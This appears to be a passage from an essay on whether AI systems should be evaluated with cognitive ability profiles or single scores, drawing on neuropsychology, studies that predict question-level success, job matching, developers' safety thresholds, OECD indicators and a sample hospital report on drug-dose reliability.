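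(0.41 + 0.38 + 0.33 + 0.31 + 0.29) / √(5 + 20 × 0.5) = 0.44

and accounts for about 20% of the variance. The best possible weighting of the five scores would account for 22% under the same assumption, which is close to the 21% that the researchers reported.

A separate score can add more if it measures something the overall score leaves out. *Pathways to functional outcomes in schizophrenia spectrum disorders* (2021) cites research in which social cognition helped explain how well people with schizophrenia functioned, beyond what their other cognitive scores explained. How much separate scores add also depends on the outcome being predicted. *Cognitive Abilities and School Achievement* describes a study of 12,915 ninth-graders in which measures of reasoning, working memory and speed contributed about 11% of the variance in mathematics grades and almost nothing in German grades.

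These results suggest that a profile doesn't greatly improve forecasts of how well a person will do overall. But an average has an advantage in predicting overall outcomes, because a scale of daily activities adds up washing, dressing, cooking and so on, and a person can lose points on it in many ways. A therapist deciding what to practise with a patient needs to know whether he burns dinner because he forgets the pan or because he can't see the left side of the stove, and she can't learn that from a total. For the same reason, clinicians look for specific deficits in people with TSC who have a normal IQ. None of the studies above directly tested whether profiles improve such decisions, which would mean giving some clinicians a profile and others only an IQ and comparing how well their patients did.

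*Pitfalls in research on ecological validity of novel executive function tests* (2024) warns that researchers sometimes mistake a test's resemblance to everyday tasks for evidence that it predicts how people function in everyday life. For example, a test in which the patient plans a shopping trip may look more relevant than card sorting but predict everyday functioning no better. AI benchmarks that imitate office work also need to be checked for whether they predict performance in real office work.

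### Predicting whether an AI system will get a question right

AI evaluators can test predictions much more easily than neuropsychologists can, because they can ask a model thousands of questions and check its answers. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tested predictions using the ADeLe method, which rates how much of each ability a question demands. They used 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and 15 language models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's o1.

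For each model, a simple program was trained to predict success on a question from 19 ratings of that question. Eleven ratings concern mental abilities such as attention and logical reasoning, five concern areas of knowledge, and the other three are how unusual the question is, how long it would take, and how hard the answer is to guess.

A predictor's score is how often it gives a question the model got right a higher chance of success than one the model got wrong. Guessing would score 50%. The table below shows the scores for four kinds of predictor, averaged over the models with more weight on the stronger ones. I added the benchmark average for comparison. It gives every question the same chance, so it can't rank one question above another.

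| Basis of the prediction | Familiar kinds of question | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's average score | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One rating of the question's difficulty | 73% | 70% | 70% |
| A numerical summary of the question's wording | 81% | 74% | 48% |
| A language model trained on the questions | 84% | 79% | 69% |
| The 19 demand ratings | 84% | 81% | 75% |

The demand ratings did as well as the trained language model on familiar questions and better on unfamiliar ones. Training the simple program took four seconds for each model, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the language model. Its probabilities were also accurate, with an average error of about one percentage point on familiar questions and four on new benchmarks.

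The average score is too weak a baseline, though, because it contains no information about the question. The fairest comparison in the table is with a single rating of difficulty. For the *Nature* version of the study, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate how hard each question was from 1 to 5. The 19 ratings beat this single rating by 11 percentage points on familiar questions and by 5 on new benchmarks. A finer scale might have narrowed the gap, because many pairs of questions tie on a five-point scale.

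The program that got 84% did not use ability profiles, so its result doesn't show that profiles improve predictions. It was given the demands of each question and learned from the model's past answers how much weight to give each one. Zhou and colleagues separately tried predicting from the profile itself, by subtracting each demand from the matching ability and combining the results. This method got 76%, only slightly better than the 73% from a single difficulty rating. The comparison isn't quite even, because the profile method did not learn how to weight the abilities, while the program with the single rating could learn from past answers.

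The three ratings unrelated to mental abilities did surprisingly well by themselves, scoring 74% on familiar questions. On new benchmarks they fell to 64%, while the ratings of abilities and knowledge alone scored 73%. So the ability and knowledge ratings carry information that transfers to new material.

To see what these percentages are worth, imagine a company that lets o1 answer most questions but sends the riskiest fifth to a person. The model got 84% of the questions right. If the risk scores follow bell curves, the company would catch these shares of the model's mistakes:

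| How the company picks the riskiest fifth | Mistakes caught |
|---|---|
| At random | 20% |
| One difficulty rating, new benchmarks | 37% |
| 19 demand ratings, new benchmarks | 41% |
| 19 demand ratings, familiar questions | 62% |

Most of the gain on new benchmarks comes from having any rating of the question. The 19 ratings add a little more, and would be much more useful to a company that had already collected o1's answers to similar questions.

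These models are old, and the stronger ones were harder to predict on new benchmarks. For o1, the figure fell from 85% on familiar questions to 71%, while for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, it fell only from 88% to 83%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions. Today's leading models would find even fewer of the questions hard, so the method needs harder questions before anyone can rely on it to predict how those models will perform.

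A model's answers also depend on more than its ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same demand ratings to estimate the risk of failure before a model answers. It argues that evaluators should also measure propensities, meaning what a system tends to do. Burnell and colleagues agree, and give willingness to take risks as an example. The tendency to guess, which separated Claude Opus 5.5 from Gemini 4 Argon, is another.

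### Matching AI systems to jobs

Companies usually want to know which work to give an AI system, not how it will answer one question. Prunty and colleagues tried to determine this by matching the profiles of their six systems with the requirements of different kinds of work.

The researchers got the requirements by giving employees a questionnaire. They excluded respondents who did not finish, rushed, or failed a quiz on what the capabilities meant, which left 410 of 539. Each person picked the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18 that included checking, researching and building rapport. For each activity, they then designed a "robot helper" by choosing the five capabilities it would need most and dividing 100 points among them.

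People in very different jobs gave similar answers. For nearly every activity, they gave the most points to planning, knowledge of facts, working memory, language and remembering procedures. They differed on the abilities that got fewer points, with warehouse workers giving more to spatial reasoning and people in hospitality and sales giving more to understanding what others think and feel.

The matching rule is a weighted average of a system's scores on the study's logarithmic scale, with the employees' points as weights. (This is the same as a geometric mean of the capabilities before taking logarithms, so a low score hurts more than it would in an ordinary average of those capabilities.) Take an invented activity with weights of 40% for action planning, 30% for factual knowledge, 20% for language and 10% for social cognition. Gemini 3.1 Pro gets

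0.4 × 4.25 + 0.3 × 6.25 + 0.2 × 5.03 + 0.1 × 4.79 = 5.1

and GPT-4o-mini gets

0.4 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 5.73 + 0.2 × 4.93 + 0.1 × 4.18 = 3.1

If the activity instead needs 50% social cognition, 30% language and 20% knowledge, the scores are 5.2 and 4.7. GPT-4o-mini scores almost as high because the activity hardly uses its worst ability.

In the real results, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities and Gemini 3 Flash second. The other four systems overlapped, although GPT-4o-mini ranked highest among them for building rapport. Gemini 3.1 Pro also kept first place when Prunty and colleagues varied how far strengths could make up for weaknesses, except for administrative work at the most lenient setting.

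A company that wanted one system for everything would not have needed the profiles. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall accuracy on the benchmark questions, and it also had the highest suitability score in all 18 cases. Prunty and colleagues did not test whether their suitability scores predict success at work better than overall accuracy does, but these rankings give no reason to expect a large difference when choosing between these six systems.

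The profiles may be more useful for choosing between tasks, which a single score per system does not allow. The researchers combined suitability with importance and identified researching, administration and data analysis as the most promising work to hand over. At one company, with 35 respondents, communicating and researching stood out. Problem solving and computer use were also important there, but many of the systems were poorly suited to them.

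However, the employees rated how important each capability was, not how much of it the work required. For example, language is the most important ability for reading out a list of names, but the task requires very little of it. A manager can therefore use suitability scores to judge whether one system matches the work better than another, but not whether either is good enough. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using the scores to decide what to pilot.

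A more worrying problem is that people overlook abilities they use without thinking. The employees seldom chose object permanence, even though it was among the weakest abilities in every system's profile. Hardly anyone would list knowing that a box still exists when it is out of sight as a requirement for warehouse work, so the matching rule would give this serious weakness almost no weight.

The researchers have not checked the scores against the systems' performance in real jobs. In their simulations, the method correctly ranked 90% of pairs by suitability, but those simulations build in the method's own assumptions. To test the scores in practice, researchers could give several systems the same work, measure the results, and compare how well suitability scores and overall accuracy predicted them.

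### When one number is enough

Someone who wants a general assistant for letters, recipes and the occasional spreadsheet can reasonably start with a ranking. Their tasks are varied, mistakes usually do little harm, and they can switch to another system if the first one works poorly. If their tasks resemble the mix of tasks in an index, the index will be a decent estimate of how often they will be satisfied. Reading nine scores would take longer and often lead to the same choice.

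A single score is also enough for a shortlist, provided that the company then tests the shortlisted models on its own work. The main risk is that the company will exclude a specialized model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, before testing it.

Separate scores are worth the extra effort when a decision depends on particular abilities. A company that uses one model to read invoices and another to answer customers needs to know which is better at each task. A low score on one ability may also rule out a system whatever its other strengths, as with a model that invents drug doses. A developer who wants to improve a model needs to know which of its abilities are weak.

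### Separate thresholds for separate dangers

The clearest case for separate scores comes from the leading AI developers' safety frameworks, which are company policies on how dangerous a model's abilities can become before the company must add safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) sets separate "High" thresholds for biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the biological and chemical threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with only basic training create a known threat. It reaches the self-improvement threshold if it would help each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would.

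The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly has separate levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, among others. The companies revise these documents often, so the thresholds may have changed since.

An average would be useless here. Suppose that a company scores two models from 0 to 100 on each danger and requires safeguards at 70:

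| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | AI research | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| B | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Model A needs strict safeguards and model B needs none, although their average scores are the same. A developer could even lower model A's average by making it worse at hacking, without making its biology ability any less dangerous.

An average can hide one high score among several dangers, just as it can hide one low score among several abilities. The natural single number for dangers would therefore be the maximum, but it would still be a poor guide because it doesn't show which danger is high. The remedy depends on the danger, since a filter for questions about pathogens, for example, doesn't stop a cyberattack.

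Companies have based safety decisions on a model's possible abilities in a single area. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, but not in the other two areas it tracked.

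The frameworks are a reason to report several numbers, but not a particular reason to borrow the domains of neuropsychology. Biology and cybersecurity are areas of hazard rather than mental faculties, and a model that helps to make a weapon may use knowledge, planning and the ability to read diagrams together. A high score for memory or planning would not show that a model was dangerous, and no one could set a sensible safety threshold for planning in general.

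### A profile for policymakers

Governments have to plan for AI in general rather than for one product. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its AI Capability Indicators for this purpose in June 2025. The indicators came from the same project as Chokron's chapter on testing children and machines.

The indicators have nine scales, each with five levels, where level 5 is the closest to full human ability. In the 2025 edition, the OECD put AI at level 3 for language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory, and at level 2 for social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; object handling; and robotic intelligence. These ratings describe AI at the end of 2024, so they are well out of date.

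An education ministry could use such a profile to ask which school subjects depend on abilities that AI already has, and a health ministry could ask whether robots will soon be able to lift patients. Neither ministry could answer its question from the average of the nine ratings, 2.4. But the profile is coarse, since all nine ratings are within one level of each other. It also describes the state of the technology, and the best language system and the best robot may be different machines, so a hospital could not use it to choose a product.

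Only some of the scales, such as metacognition and memory, measure mental faculties in the neuropsychologist's sense. Robotic intelligence is closer to a type of work that requires vision, planning and movement together. This mixture is sensible for policymakers, because they need the scales to relate to jobs and schools more than to theories of the mind.

### A model report

Clinical reports begin with the reason for the referral, and an AI report could do the same. The example below is for a hospital that wants to know whether a model will admit when it doesn't know a drug dose. It uses figures Artificial Analysis published in October 2026 and the accuracy calculated from them earlier.

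**Question:** Can staff rely on Claude Opus 5.5 for drug doses without checking each answer?

The tests used mostly English text, with the model at its maximum effort setting. They did not include the hospital's own instructions, software or drug database.

**Comparison group:** Two other AI models from the same month. There is no human sample, so the report gives no percentiles.

| Area | Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% interval | Comparison |
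|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | About 65% | 63–67% | Gemini 4 Argon, 48% |
| Wrong answers when it did not have the right one | 50% | 47–53% | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |
| Expert-level knowledge questions | 58% | 54–62% | GPT-6 Astra, 50% |
| Expert-level reasoning questions | 78% | 74–82% | GPT-6 Astra, 78% |
| Scientific research tasks | 59% | 47–71% | GPT-6 Astra, 63% |
| Same answer when a question is reworded | No score in the index | – | – |
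| Reading scanned charts and labels | No separate score in the index | – | – |
| Attention and switching between tasks | No separate score in the index | – | – |
| Remembering corrections in later sessions | No score in the index | – | – |

Performance has not been tested for this purpose on drug doses specifically, doses for children, questions about drugs that do not exist, or the way busy staff word their questions.

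Staff should not rely on the model without checking its answers, because roughly one in five of its full answers to factual questions was wrong. About one in 25 of Gemini 4 Argon's full answers was wrong, but it gave the right answer less often. The hospital should test both models with access to its drug database, which may remove much of their need to guess.

**Headline score:** 58 on the Intelligence Index. Newer models have since overtaken it.

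The intervals account only for the limited number of questions, so the true uncertainty is larger. The gaps are specific to the index, and another test may already cover one of them. Whoever writes the report should look for such a test before the hospital pays for a new one.

Even a complete report would not settle the hospital's question. Burnell and colleagues insist that cognitive profiles are no substitute for testing a system on the work it will do. The hospital's pharmacists could write 300 questions of the kind staff ask, include some about drugs that do not exist, and check every answer. If 1% of the model's answers were dangerously wrong, the chance of seeing no such answer in 300 would be

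0.99³⁰⁰ = 5%

so a clean result would be fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1%. The profile helps the pharmacists to decide what those questions should be about.
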